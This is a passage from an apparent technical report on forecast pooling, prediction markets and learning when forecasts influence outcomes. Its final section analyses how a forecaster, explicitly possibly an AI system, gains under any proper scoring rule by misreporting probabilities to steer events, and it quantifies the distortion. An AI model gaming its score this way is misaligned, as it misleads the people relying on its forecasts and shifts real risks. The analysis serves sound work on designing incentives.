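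The condition covers events about the entire infinite sequence, so it is easy to violate. Someone who is certain that it rains independently with a 60% chance each day considers every finite run of weather possible. But she gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of 70%, and her forecast will stay at 60% however often it rains.

### How long it takes

Suppose the true chance is 70% every time, one model gives 70% and its rival gives 60%. The rival's expected disadvantage per round is

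0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216 nats,

where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. This is the same 0.0216 that the bettor above lost at a correct price. If the models start with equal weights, odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the correct one require a log ratio of ln 99, or 4.60. On average that takes 4.60/0.0216, about 213 rounds.

Individual histories vary a good deal. Each yes adds 0.154 to the log ratio and each no subtracts 0.288, so a run of noes can undo much of the correct model's gain. After 213 rounds, the wrong model still has the larger weight in about 6% of histories.

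For small errors, the time needed grows with the inverse square of the error. A rival that gives 69% loses 0.000235 nats a round, so reaching the same odds of 99 to 1 takes about 19,500 rounds, or more than 50 years of daily questions. The pooled forecast is hardly affected, because it is never off by more than one point. But anyone who wants to know which of two good models is correct, perhaps because they disagree about something else, will learn very little from their weights.

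### When every model is wrong

Suppose the true chance is still 70%, but the pool consists of one model that gives 50% and another that gives 80%. The first has a relative entropy of 0.082 from the truth and the second 0.028. The weight shifts to the second model, reaching odds of 99 to 1 in its favor after about 85 rounds on average, and the pooled forecast converges on 80%.

A fixed mixture with one third of the weight on the first model and two thirds on the second would have given exactly 70%, the true probability. Even the pool's initial equal weights gave 65%, which is closer to the truth than the 80% it converges to. Learning therefore makes the expected excess loss about five times larger, raising it from 0.006 a round at the start to 0.028 in the limit. The regret bound still holds, but Neyman and Roughgarden's gradient method would do better here because its regret is measured against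 the best fixed mixture.

*Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues) proves the general result for Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs about an event whose chance is constant. If one bettor has a higher expected log score than all the others, she almost surely ends up with all the wealth, and the price converges to her belief, which need not equal the true probability. This is because, by the law of large numbers, the log of the ratio of her wealth to any other bettor's grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

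"Better" here means closer to the true probability in relative entropy, which is not always closer in percentage points. If two bettors believe 30% and 80%, the midpoint is 55%, but the bettor at 80% wins only if the true chance is above about 56.1%.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows the same phenomenon in Bayesian learning. If observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, then under certain technical conditions the Bayesian's probability concentrates on the model or models with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. If the true chance is 50% and two models give 30% and 70%, neither has an advantage, and the log of their weight ratio is a random walk with steps of 0.847 up or down. The pool then swings forever between near-certainty in the first model and near-certainty in the second.

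One remedy is to add more models. If a pool contains a model for every whole percentage from 1% to 99%, one of them is always within half a percentage point of a constant chance in that range, and the pool's total regret is at most ln 99, or 4.6 nats. The simulated market of Beygelzimer and colleagues also reached the true chance because one of its 100 random beliefs was almost bound to be close. This remedy doesn't help if the chance varies with something that none of the models track.

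### Traders who spend and save

People in a real market also take money out. In work on the market selection hypothesis, economists have studied whether accurate traders still win when this happens.

Blume and Easley found in 1992 that if everyone saves by the same rule, the traders who maximise expected log wealth eventually own everything, according to Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000). If nobody invests that way, the richest traders need not be the most accurate. Sandroni and, later, Blume and Easley, in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), let traders choose how much to save. Kets and colleagues summarise the two papers as showing that the surviving traders then have the most accurate beliefs, provided that markets are complete (traders can bet on every contingency) and everyone discounts the future at the same rate.

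The proviso about discounting matters because, as Blume and Easley show, discount factors and beliefs together determine which traders survive in complete markets. In the simplest case, a trader's prospects depend on the logarithm of her discount factor minus the relative entropy of her beliefs from the truth. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A trader who knows this but values next period at 0.95 of the present will lose out to one who believes 60% and values it at 0.98. The second trader's greater patience raises her relative prospects by 0.031 a round, while her error lowers them by only 0.0216. The accurate trader loses out because she spends too much of her money. This can't happen in a scored pool, because a model's weight can't be spent.

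Among Bayesian traders whose priors allow for the truth, the market also favors those with fewer parameters to learn. This is consistent with what happens to the statistician who estimates what her rival already knows. Blume and Easley find that the selection hypothesis fails when markets are incomplete, and that survival can then depend on the traders' payoff functions.

### Bettors who stay in business

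Several traders can survive if they bet cautiously, even without saving or spending. Kets and colleagues simulated traders who bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. In one market, the true chance was 60%, but one trader believed it was 30% and the other believed it was 80%. With full Kelly betting, the trader who believed 80% ended up with all the wealth, and the price went to 80%. When both bet only 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived, and the average price over the last 10,000 of 100,000 rounds was about 60%. The pattern was the same with very risk-averse traders.

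Fractional Kelly bettors defer partly to the price, which protects whichever trader is poorer. In the earlier example, the two traders believe 50% and 80%, and the true chance is 70%. If both bet half the Kelly amount and the second trader has nearly all the money, the price is close to 80% and the first trader bets as if she believed 65%. That is a better forecast than 80%, so she gains. When the first trader has nearly all the money, the price is close to 50%, and the second trader gains because she also bets as if she believed 65%. Both survive as long as they bet less than about 72% of the Kelly amount.

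Kets and colleagues concluded that the survival of less accurate traders makes the market more accurate. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, analysed the two-trader case mathematically and largely disagreed. Both traders can survive only if one belief is too high and the other too low. The price then almost surely keeps returning close to each belief, so it never settles. Its long-run average is generally biased towards the trader whose belief has the smaller relative entropy with respect to the truth. With a true chance of 20%, beliefs of 10% and 32%, and bets at 96% of the Kelly amount, the average price was 31.9%, further from the truth than the 10% belief.

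Bottazzi and Giachini also repeated the simulation with bets of 1% of the Kelly amount a million times, and found a gap between the average price and the true probability for many values of that probability. They think Kets and colleagues missed the gap because prices in successive rounds are strongly correlated, which made the earlier confidence intervals too wide. Bottazzi and Giachini did use an approximation to confirm that the bias vanishes as the bets become vanishingly small. But betting 1% of the Kelly amount implies a coefficient of relative risk aversion between 75 and 120, while at most 6% of subjects were above 1.37 in a classic laboratory experiment that they cite. At the more realistic fractions of a quarter or a half, the bias is much larger.

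Part of the original claim still holds. In the published version, Bottazzi and Giachini (2019) report that when more than one trader survives, the average price approximates the true probability with less information loss than any individual belief. The average price therefore has a better logarithmic score than every trader's belief, even where a trader's belief is closer to the true probability in percentage points. This result applies only to the average over many rounds, and the price in any one round may be almost anywhere between the two traders' beliefs.

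Learning from prices can help or hurt. Bottazzi and Giachini considered a trader who replaces her belief each round with the last price. In their calculations, she makes money if she is too small to affect the market. But if she is one of the two main traders, the price moves steadily to the other trader's belief, even if she knew the true probability at the start, because she has discarded her own information. By contrast, Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, found that prices can be more accurate than the most accurate trader when traders learn naively from them. In an earlier draft, Massari explains that under ordinary selection, opposite biases can no longer cancel out once the best trader owns everything. The two results may differ because the traders keep different amounts of their own opinion.

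### Traders who leave out different things

Most of the wrong models so far have given the same forecast every time. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, studied people who reason correctly from data but consider different variables relevant. A fundamentalist predicts a share price from the company's accounts, while a chartist uses past prices. Each has effectively unlimited data, so she knows exactly how often the price rises for each value of the variables she uses. They tell each other their forecasts, revise them, and repeat.

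One of their numerical examples can be put in terms of these two traders. The accounts are weak or strong, the trend is down or up, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| Accounts | Trend | True chance of a rise | Fundamentalist | Chartist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Down | 87.5% | 50% | 56.25% |
| Weak | Up | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong | Down | 25% | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| Strong | Up | 87.5% | 56.25% | 50% |

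The price usually rises when the two signs agree and usually doesn't when they differ, but each trader sees only one sign and can't tell whether they agree. Both traders are perfectly calibrated. Neither changes their forecast after hearing the other's, because each considers the other's variable irrelevant. The true chance of a rise lies outside the range of their forecasts in every row, so no weighted average of the two can be right, however long the record.

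This is worse than the case of the pool with models at 50% and 80%, where a suitable mixture existed. Mailath and Samuelson show that the problem is fairly general. If the traders' variables don't overlap and together are just enough to determine whether the event occurs, there are always some cases in which the correct forecast lies outside the range of the traders' forecasts. Mailath and Samuelson see a tension for prediction markets, because the differences that make people trade generally prevent the market from combining all their information.

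Incompatible views of what is relevant are a bigger obstacle to convergence than scattered information. In *Predicting Uncertain Outcomes Using Information Markets*, Chen, Chu and Mullen use as their benchmark the price that traders with a common prior would reach if they told one another everything they knew. A market that reaches this price has pooled private information about a single question, without needing a long record to identify good forecasters. Mailath and Samuelson found that something similar is possible when views differ, provided they don't differ too much. In a large crowd, the average forecast will probably be close to that of someone who knows everything relevant, even if each member observes only a few facts. This requires that most members take the important variables into account and that their announced forecasts reveal what they have observed.

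## What convergence means when outcomes respond to the pooled forecast

The convergence results for rain no longer apply directly when a printed forecast changes the chance of the event. To isolate this effect, we assume that no model adjusts its forecast to influence events and that only the printed pooled forecast affects the outcome.

Two models are enough to show what can happen. A high model always gives an event a 90% chance, and a low model always gives it 10%. They start with equal weights, and the basic weighting rule updates them. If the high model has weight *w*, the pooled forecast is *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*w*. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of the high model by 9 and each no divides them by 9, so the weights depend only on how many more yeses than noes there have been:

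| Yeses minus noes | Weight of high model | Pooled forecast | True chance if *f*(*p*) = *p* | True chance if *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.900 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 0.988 | 89.0% | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 89.9% | 89.9% | 10.1% |

When noes are ahead, the picture is the mirror image, with the low model in the lead.

### A self-fulfilling event

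Suppose first that the event is fully self-fulfilling, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*. A yes has probability *p* and changes the high model's weight to 0.9*w*/*p*. A no has probability 1 − *p* and changes it to 0.1*w*/(1 − *p*). The expected new weight is therefore

*p* × 0.9*w*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.1*w*/(1 − *p*) = 0.9*w* + 0.1*w* = *w*.

The high model's weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 almost surely converges. This one can't converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because every outcome changes the odds by a factor of 9, so one model ends up with all the weight. Since the expected weight never changes, the probability that this is the high model equals its starting weight, here 50%. If its starting weight were 0.2, the probability would be 20%.

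The probability of any series of outcomes is the product of the pooled forecasts for those outcomes. Under the weighting rule, this product equals the weighted average of the probabilities that the two models gave to the whole series. The outcomes therefore behave exactly as if a coin toss at the start had permanently set the event's chance at either 90% or 10%. An observer who saw only the forecasts and the outcomes could not tell this event from rain with a fixed but unknown chance.

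The pool settles quickly, with one model reaching odds of 729 to 1 in fewer than four rounds on average. The model favoured by the first outcome wins 90% of the time. The winner's record then looks excellent and its rival's very poor. But because the pooled forecast was exactly right in every round, including the first, the changing weights did not improve its accuracy, though they did determine how likely the event would be.

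### A self-defeating event

Now suppose that *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. When the newspaper prints 82%, the true chance is 18%, so the next outcome will probably push the forecast back to 50%. The outcome after that moves it to either 82% or 18%. The weights never settle, because whenever one model has more weight than the other, the next outcome will probably reduce it.

The forecast moves only between neighbouring rows of the table. In the long run, it moves up between any two rows as often as it moves down, which determines the share of rounds it spends in each. It is 50%, the only correct forecast, in 40% of rounds, 82% or 18% in about 49%, and more extreme in the remaining 11%. Averaged over all rounds, it is 40 percentage points from the true chance.

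The regret bound holds however long the series runs. With two models and equal starting weights, the pool's total log loss never exceeds the better model's by more than ln 2, or 0.69. In the long run half the answers are yes, so the pool and each model lose an average of 1.204 a round. A newspaper that printed 50% every time would have lost only 0.693 a round.

Part of the problem is that the rule reacts so strongly to each outcome. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 1, each outcome would change the odds by a factor of only 1.25, and the average gap between the forecast and the true chance would fall from 40 points to 16. But the regret bound would rise from 0.69 to 6.9.

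A better remedy is to add a model that always gives 50%. After N rounds in which yeses lead noes by *k*, the weights of the high, middle and low models, if they started equal, are in the proportions

0.6^N × 3^*k* : 1 : 0.6^N × 3^(−*k*).

The factor 0.6^N shrinks by 40% a round, so the middle model's weight approaches 100% unless *k* grows in proportion to N. *k* doesn't grow that fast, because whenever yeses lead, the pooled forecast is above 50% and the next outcome is more likely to be a no. The lead therefore grows no faster than it would in a series of fair coin tosses, which is like the square root of N. As the middle model gains weight, the pooled forecast converges to 50%. Even if the middle model started with a weight of one in a million, it would typically hold most of the weight after about 30 rounds.

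The middle model wins even though, while its weight is still tiny, one of the other two models has a better expected score in 60% of rounds. When the newspaper prints 82%, for example, the true chance is 18%, and the low model's 10% is much closer than 50%. But when the low model scores well, its weight rises, which lowers the printed forecast and makes a yes more likely. The middle model loses 0.693 whatever the outcome, while the other two alternate between small losses and very large ones.

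### Regret for forecasts that nobody published

As with the bank runs, the pool's regret compares the models only on outcomes that the pool helped to cause, not on those that each model's own forecast would have caused. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) identified the same problem in the more general case where a player repeatedly chooses an action and an adversary's later responses may depend on it. They point out that ordinary regret describes an odd situation in which the adversary reacts to the player's actual choices while the player secretly makes different ones. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret has no natural interpretation once the adversary adapts.

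Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret instead:

policy regret = the player's total loss − the total loss if she had followed the best competing policy from the start.

The second term lets the adversary respond to the competing policy. For a pool, the natural competing policy is to print one model's forecast every time. The version of ordinary regret that Arora and colleagues criticise at least accounts for the immediate effect of a different current action. A pool's regret omits even this effect, because it scores every model on the single outcome that followed the printed forecast.

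The two measures can differ in either direction. In the example of the self-defeating event with only the high and low models, if the newspaper had printed 90% every time, the true chance would always have been 10%, and the average loss would have been 2.08 instead of 1.20. The pool looks about as good as its models when judged by ordinary regret, but it did far better than either model would have done if the newspaper had printed that model's forecast every time.

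Ordinary regret and policy regret can also disagree in the other direction. This can happen with the self-fulfilling event when one model forecasts 50%, another forecasts 90%, and both start with equal weight. In half of all histories the 50% model wins. The pool then loses 0.693 a round, while the 90% model loses 1.204 on the same outcomes, so the pool seems to have chosen well by ordinary regret. But if the newspaper had printed 90% throughout, the event would have happened 90% of the time and the loss would have been only 0.325 a round. Policy regret grows by about 0.368 a round, reaching 368 after a thousand rounds.

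Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by making the alternatives it is compared with look bad. In their example, whenever the player chooses a certain action, the adversary imposes the maximum loss on every action in the next round. A player who keeps choosing that action has almost no regret, because every alternative does equally badly, but she has not learned to choose well. The pool that settles at 50% ends up in a similar position, though nobody designed it to.

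No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adversary. In Arora and colleagues' proof, the adversary picks an action that the player has some chance *c* of choosing in the first round. If she chooses it, she loses 1 in every later round whatever she does. Otherwise, she never loses anything. Her ordinary regret is zero because her later choices don't affect her losses. But her policy regret over T rounds is roughly *cT* on average, because a different first choice would have avoided those losses. A single published forecast that permanently ruined a bank's reputation would have this structure.

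The player can do better against an adversary that remembers only the last *m* actions. The player can divide the series into blocks longer than *m* and repeat one action throughout each block. Earlier blocks affect only the first *m* rounds of a block, so the average loss over the block is a reasonable guide to the action's loss when used consistently. Arora and colleagues show that this method turns any algorithm whose ordinary regret grows more slowly than T into one whose policy regret does too. For a standard algorithm choosing among a fixed set of actions, ordinary regret grows at about the square root of T, while the modified algorithm's policy regret grows at about T^(2/3).

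A newspaper could apply the method by printing one model's forecast at a time and recording how well it scored. It would then lose the main convenience of a pool, which is being able to score every model in every round, whether or not anyone acts on its forecast. The method also rewards low loss rather than accuracy, so for the self-fulfilling event it would favor a forecast of 90% over one of 50%, even though either would be accurate once printed.

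### The betting-market proof with outcomes that respond

Badulina and colleagues proved that a betting market converges on the true probabilities if one of its bettors forecasts them accurately enough. Does the proof still work if the true probability is *f*(*m*), where *m* is the market's own forecast? The following extension of their argument is original to this report.

Suppose one bettor always forecasts *f*(*m*), so that she is right about the chance the market itself produces. The bets determine *m*, and *m* determines the chance of the event before the outcome occurs. The proof needs only the chance of each outcome given everything known when betting closes, and *f*(*m*) is such a chance. Its central inequality becomes

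expected change in her log wealth ≥ ν × D(*f*(*m*), *m*),

where ν is the fraction of her wealth that she stakes and D is relative entropy. The term for her own errors has vanished because she makes none. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the squared gaps between *m* and *f*(*m*) have a finite sum.

The proof does not require the true probability to be independent of the bets. The conditions on her starting wealth and stakes still apply, and *f* must keep the probability of every outcome above a fixed minimum. If she stakes all her wealth each round, the earlier limit on the expected number of rounds with large errors also holds.

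Her task, however, is harder than forecasting rain. Her own bet affects *m*, so she has to find a forecast that will be right after she has placed it. Suppose the event is self-defeating, she provides 20% of the money bet, and the other bettors' average forecast is 90%. The market forecast must then satisfy

*m* = 0.2 × (1 − *m*) + 0.8 × 0.9,

which gives *m* = 76.7%. She forecasts 23.3%, and that is the true chance. To work this out she needs to know *f*, her share of the money bet and the others' average forecast.

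If *f* is continuous, such a forecast always exists, by the same argument that guarantees a fixed point, but it may not exist if *f* has a jump. In the road-closure example, the chance of a jam is 80% when the forecast is below 50% and zero otherwise. If the other bettors average 30%, the accurate bettor can forecast 80% and be right as long as she provides less than 40% of the money. As she wins money from the others, her share would eventually reach 40%, and then she could no longer be accurate. Forecasting 80% would push the market to 50% or more and close the road, while forecasting zero would keep the market below 50% and leave the road open.

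The extended proof shows that *m* and *f*(*m*) come to agree, and how useful that is depends on *f*. If *f* is continuous and has a single fixed point, the market forecast converges to it, as it does to 50% for the self-defeating event. If *f* has several fixed points, the proof doesn't determine which one the market approaches, or even that it stays near any one of them. If the other bettors still have enough money, they could all change their minds at once and move the market from 10% to 90%, and it might agree with *f* both before and after.

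For the fully self-fulfilling event, the conclusion is trivially true, because *m* equals *f*(*m*) whatever the bettors do. The accurate bettor copies the market, so she neither gains nor loses money and survives, as the theorem requires. The bettors at 90% and 10% compete for the rest of the money, and chance determines the final price.

The theorem also does not explain why the 50% model succeeded with the self-defeating event. That model's error equals the market's distance from 50%, so we can't know that its squared errors have a finite sum until we know that the market converges. It won because of how its particular rivals behaved. Badulina and colleagues' second theorem, which shows that inaccurate bettors lose everything, does not extend in the same way, because it assumes that the true probabilities depend on a state that evolves independently of the market. Here they depend on how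 the money is divided among the bettors.

### Traders who overlook their own influence

Economists met these problems when they asked whether traders could learn rational expectations, meaning expectations that match the prices they lead to. In *Learning to be Rational* (1982), Lawrence Blume and David Easley considered traders who use Bayesian updating to choose among a finite list of models. They later explained in *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning* (1993) that a model may be correct when everyone believes it but wrong while people still give weight to alternatives. Traders who overlook this may settle on incorrect beliefs or never settle at all.

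If the pool contains only models at 10% and 90%, then under the bank-run response function from the start of the report, each is exactly right once it has all the weight. At equal weights, however, the newspaper prints 50% and the true chance of a run is 47.6%, so both are wrong. This early error slightly favours the low model, and the high model wins in about 47% of histories instead of half. Blume and Easley describe a more disruptive possibility, in which a trader with the best model grows richer, her wealth changes the relationship between information and prices, and her model stops being the best. When the event is self-defeating, the high and low models each repeatedly lose their advantage as they gain weight.

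Such failures are not inevitable. Frierman's *An Inquiry into the Effects of Learning and Differential Information* analyses a simple version of Blume and Easley's economy. It finds that if total excess demand (the difference between what traders want to buy and what is for sale) meets classical conditions, the rational-expectations equilibrium is unique and learning leads to it from any starting point.

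Traders can also do better by allowing for the effects of learning, and Blume and Easley cite several models from the 1980s in which such traders can reach rational expectations. But the traders must correctly model the whole learning process, not just its endpoint. How prices evolve depends on what other traders believed at the start, so each trader needs beliefs about the others' beliefs, about their beliefs about hers, and so on. With so many possibilities to consider, Bayesian learning will typically fail to produce correct forecasts.

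An ordinary statistical method is easier to use, but it also ignores the effect of forecasts on outcomes. In *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification* (1986), Bray and Savin studied whether traders could learn by applying standard econometric techniques to a market in which producers must decide before they know the price. The traders' expectations affect supply, which affects the prices they learn from. In a 2008 address quoted in Norman's *Learning Within Rational-Expectations Equilibrium* (2012), Thomas Sargent described such people as aiming "at moving targets". An outside econometrician doesn't have this problem, because her estimates don't change the data.

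### Berk–Nash equilibrium

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives a general account of where learning might settle when people's models are all wrong. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each person acts optimally given her beliefs, and her beliefs give positive probability only to her best-fitting models. These are the models with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, averaged over her actions in proportion to how often she takes them. This extends Berk's result on learning with wrong models to settings where the truth being learned depends on what people do.

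The definition applies directly to a pool if we treat the pool as a Bayesian who believes the event's chance is fixed at either 90% or 10%. She publishes her average forecast because that maximises her expected score if publication has no effect. An equilibrium is then a forecast *p* for which every model with positive weight fits *f*(*p*) at least as well as every other model in the pool.

The self-fulfilling event has three equilibria. If she publishes 90%, the high model fits perfectly, and if she publishes 10%, the low model does. At 50% the two fit equally well, so equal weights are the third equilibrium, though learning moves away from it. For the self-defeating event, publishing 90% makes the low model fit better, and publishing 10% makes the high model fit better. The only equilibrium is at 50%, with equal weights, but the weights never stay there. When we add the middle model, the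 equilibrium forecast is still 50%, but the middle model fits perfectly there and learning converges to it.

These examples are consistent with Esponda and Pouzo's results on learning. Every game in their framework has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and if behaviour converges, it converges to one of them, but convergence isn't guaranteed. They do prove convergence to any chosen equilibrium when people consider only immediate payoffs and make small mistakes that die out over time.

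One of their examples is a monopolist who can charge $2 or $10. She sells an average of 34 units at $2 and 2 units at $10, so the lower price earns more, $68 against $20. She believes that average sales equal *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true values are *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, both outside these ranges.

If the monopolist always charges $2, the best fit is *a* = 40 and *b* = 3. This model correctly predicts sales of 34 units at $2, but it also predicts sales of 10 units at $10, for a revenue of $100, so she raises the price. If she always charges $10, the models that fit the poor sales at that price imply that she would earn more at $2, so she lowers it again. Nyarko studied a special case of this problem in 1991, in work on cycles in learning with wrong models. Esponda and Pouzo note that he showed there is no steady state in which the monopolist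 keeps to one price.

In the unique Berk–Nash equilibrium, she mixes the prices, charging $2 in 35 of every 36 periods and $10 in the other. Her best fit is then *a* = 40 and *b* = 10/3, which makes both prices seem to earn about $66.70. Her forecasts are still wrong at both prices, since she expects to sell 33.3 units at $2 and 6.7 at $10, when the true averages are 34 and 2. When she always charged $2, her model fit perfectly at that price but didn't help her judge what would happen at $10.

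### Wrong models with good records

Esponda and Pouzo also discuss a government that misunderstands the public's forecasts. In their example, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government thinks any inflation reduces unemployment. Random shocks to inflation are always surprises, so the data show unemployment falling when inflation rises. The government therefore inflates, the public expects it to, and unemployment stays the same.

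Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is as expected, and falls by half a point for each point of surprise inflation. If the government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation, it ends up choosing 2.5% inflation. Zero inflation would have been better, because unemployment would still have been 5%. But at 2.5% the government's model fits the data it observes, so neither a proper score nor a calibration test on those data would expose the mistake.

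Norman studied a similar economy and proposed a way for people to escape a misguided equilibrium. In the model, people keep one hypothesis at a time, test it against new data at random intervals, and replace it with a randomly chosen one if it fails. They also occasionally make mistaken decisions, which generate evidence about policies they would otherwise never try. With enough data, a test rarely rejects a correct hypothesis or retains a badly wrong one. A misguided equilibrium is therefore easier to leave than a correct one, and people spend almost all their time near rational expectations, provided they all care about predicting accurately.

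With the self-defeating event, a newspaper using this method would print 90%, find that the event happened only 10% of the time, and try something else. A forecast near 50% would usually pass the newspaper's tests. But Norman's result assumes that the models considered include a correct one for every way people might behave. This is even more demanding than the assumption behind convergence for rain, that some model in the pool gives the true probability.

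When none of the available models is correct, several wrong ones may remain in use together. Branch and Evans (2006) studied this in a market where producers choose among ways of predicting prices. Their work built on earlier work by Brock and Hommes, in which the choice depends on recent profits. They found that more than one wrong model can remain in use even when producers adopt only the most successful. This depends partly on how strongly expectations affect prices. If a forecast of high prices leads everyone to produce more, the price falls, and a different forecast may then be more profitable. Similarly, when the event is self-defeating, the high and low models balance at equal weights, but the weighting rule keeps overshooting that balance.

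Later work has extended the idea of a best-fitting wrong model to whole economies. Molavi (2019), in *Macroeconomics with Learning and Misspecification*, defines an equilibrium in which each person holds whichever belief she can consider that is closest in relative entropy to the data the economy generates. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) treats Berk–Nash equilibria as fixed points of a mapping and studies how they move when the environment changes.

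Competition between right and wrong models is harder to analyse when the models influence outcomes. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines when people with wrong models can compete successfully in a population, judged by the payoffs they actually receive in equilibrium. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) and Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024) had considered people who make decisions alone. In the 2025 analysis, payoffs also depend on how others play, so the accuracy of a person's model does not by itself determine their payoff.

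## Why a forecaster with influence can gain by misreporting

None of the models so far has accounted for the effects of its forecast when choosing it. Suppose a newspaper hires a single forecaster, prints whatever probability she reports, and pays her by a proper scoring rule. She knows the response function *f* and wants the highest expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues studied this kind of forecaster, who could be a human expert or an AI system, and assumed that the scoring rule's designer does not know *f*.

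### Two ways to raise the score

Suppose the event is a run on a bank, and

*f*(*p*) = 0.7 + 0.3(*p* − 0.7).

Each extra point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the true chance, and the only fixed point is 70%. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster's options include these:

| Report | True chance | Score if she had reported the true chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
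| 50% | 64.0% | 0.539 | 0.039 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 70.0% | 0.580 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 80% | 73.0% | 0.606 | 0.010 | 0.596 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.620 | 0.022 | 0.598 |
| 90% | 76.0% | 0.635 | 0.039 | 0.596 |
| 100% | 79.0% | 0.668 | 0.088 | 0.580 |

Her best report is 85%, even though she knows the true chance will then be 74.5%. This report misleads readers by 10.5 points and makes a run 4.5 points more likely than an honest report would have. Claiming that a run is certain would earn her exactly as much as reporting honestly.

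The third and fourth columns show her tradeoff between a more predictable outcome and a more accurate forecast. Events with a chance near 0% or 100% are easier to predict, so even a perfectly informed forecaster expects a higher score on them. If she were forecasting rain, which she can't influence, that expected score would be the same in every row and only the loss from inaccuracy would matter. Here she can also raise her score by making the outcome more predictable.

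A small misreport can raise the forecaster's expected score by making the outcome more predictable. If she moves her report from the fixed point of 70% to 71%, the true chance becomes 70.3%. The greater predictability adds 0.0024 to her expected score, and the inaccuracy subtracts only 0.0001. The gain is roughly proportional to the change in her report, while the loss grows with the square of the error, so a small enough move in this direction raises her expected score.

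Her report also works like a bet. After reporting 70%, she scores 0.82 if the run happens and 0.02 if it doesn't, so she is 0.80 better off with a run. For any proper score, this stake in the outcome is G′(*p*), the slope of the convex curve G. The expected score changes with the report at the rate

G″(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*) + *f*′(*p*)G′(*p*),

where G″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The first term pulls the report towards the true chance. The second is her influence times her stake. At the best report, unless it is 0% or 100%, the two cancel, so

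*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)G′(*p*)/G″(*p*).

For the quadratic score, G′/G″ is *p* − 0.5. The error at 85% is therefore 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, as in the table.

Whether she overstates or understates the chance depends on the event. If the fixed point were 30% instead of 70%, her best report would be 15%, and a run would become less likely. If the forecast were mildly self-defeating, with *f*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.3(*p* − 0.7), she would understate the chance at about 66%, because that would raise the true chance from 70% to 71%. In the earlier traffic example, where *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, she would honestly report 50%. A 50% report earns the same quadratic score whether or not the event happens, so she would gain nothing by influencing the outcome.

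### Why another proper score does not restore honesty

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper score has this problem. For any such score and any forecast *p*\* strictly between 0% and 100%, they constructed a response function whose only fixed point is *p*\* and whose slope is always less than 1, but under which the forecaster does better by reporting something other than *p*\* (Proposition 1).

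The proof starts with the fully self-fulfilling event, where every forecast is correct once announced. Because G is strictly convex, some other forecast *p*′ has a higher expected score than *p*\*. We then bend the response function slightly towards *p*\*, so that only *p*\* remains correct. The expected score at *p*′ falls continuously as the bending increases, so it stays above the score at *p*\* if the bend is small enough. For example, if the event is fully self-fulfilling, a 90% forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.82, against 0.58 for *p*\* = 70%. If we bend the function so that the true chance after a 90% forecast is 88%, the expected score of that forecast is still 0.788.

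Theorem 2 shows that the problem extends beyond the one constructed example. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, then with probability 1, no report strictly between 0% and 100% is both a fixed point and the best report. The formula for the error shows that it is zero only if *f* is exactly flat at the fixed point or the fixed point falls exactly where the forecaster has no stake. A randomly drawn curve has zero probability of meeting either condition.

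The theorem excludes events like rain by assuming that flat response functions have probability zero. It also doesn't give the size of the misreport. If the slope in the bank example were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the best report would be 70.2%, which is not a fixed point but wouldn't mislead anyone.

### How large the error can be

Theorem 3 turns the formula for the error into an upper bound that also covers reports of 0% and 100%. For a yes-or-no event, the error is at most the size of the slope of *f* times the size of G′/G″, both evaluated at the report. In the bank example, the bound is 0.105, which equals the actual error.

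If we don't know the report, we can still bound the error by using the largest possible value of G′/G″. The error is then at most half the maximum slope under the quadratic score and about 0.22 times the maximum slope under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score also gives a smaller error in the bank example, 6.6 points instead of 10.5. The best report there is about 79.5%, which makes the true chance 72.8%.

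These limits also show how a pool can limit its members' misreporting. Suppose the forecaster has a weight of 0.2 and the other models all forecast 70%. Her effective slope is then 0.06, and her best report under the quadratic score is 71.4%.

Theorem 4 instead bounds the distance from the fixed point. If the slope of *f* never exceeds some limit below 1, the distance is at most the error divided by 1 minus that limit. In the bank example, this bound is 0.105/0.7 = 0.15, which is again the exact distance.

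The second bound is of little use when the slope is close to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a response function that rises almost one for one with the forecast until it reaches 80%, then stays flat. With a slope of 0.97 on the rising part, the only fixed point is 80%. But under the quadratic score, the forecaster does best by reporting 0%, which makes the true chance 2.4%. Her expected score is then 0.95, compared with 0.68 if she reports 80%. Her report is within 2.4 points of the true chance, so a calibration check might not catch it, but she has moved that chance by almost 78 points. A forecaster can therefore use a lot of influence and still have a small error.

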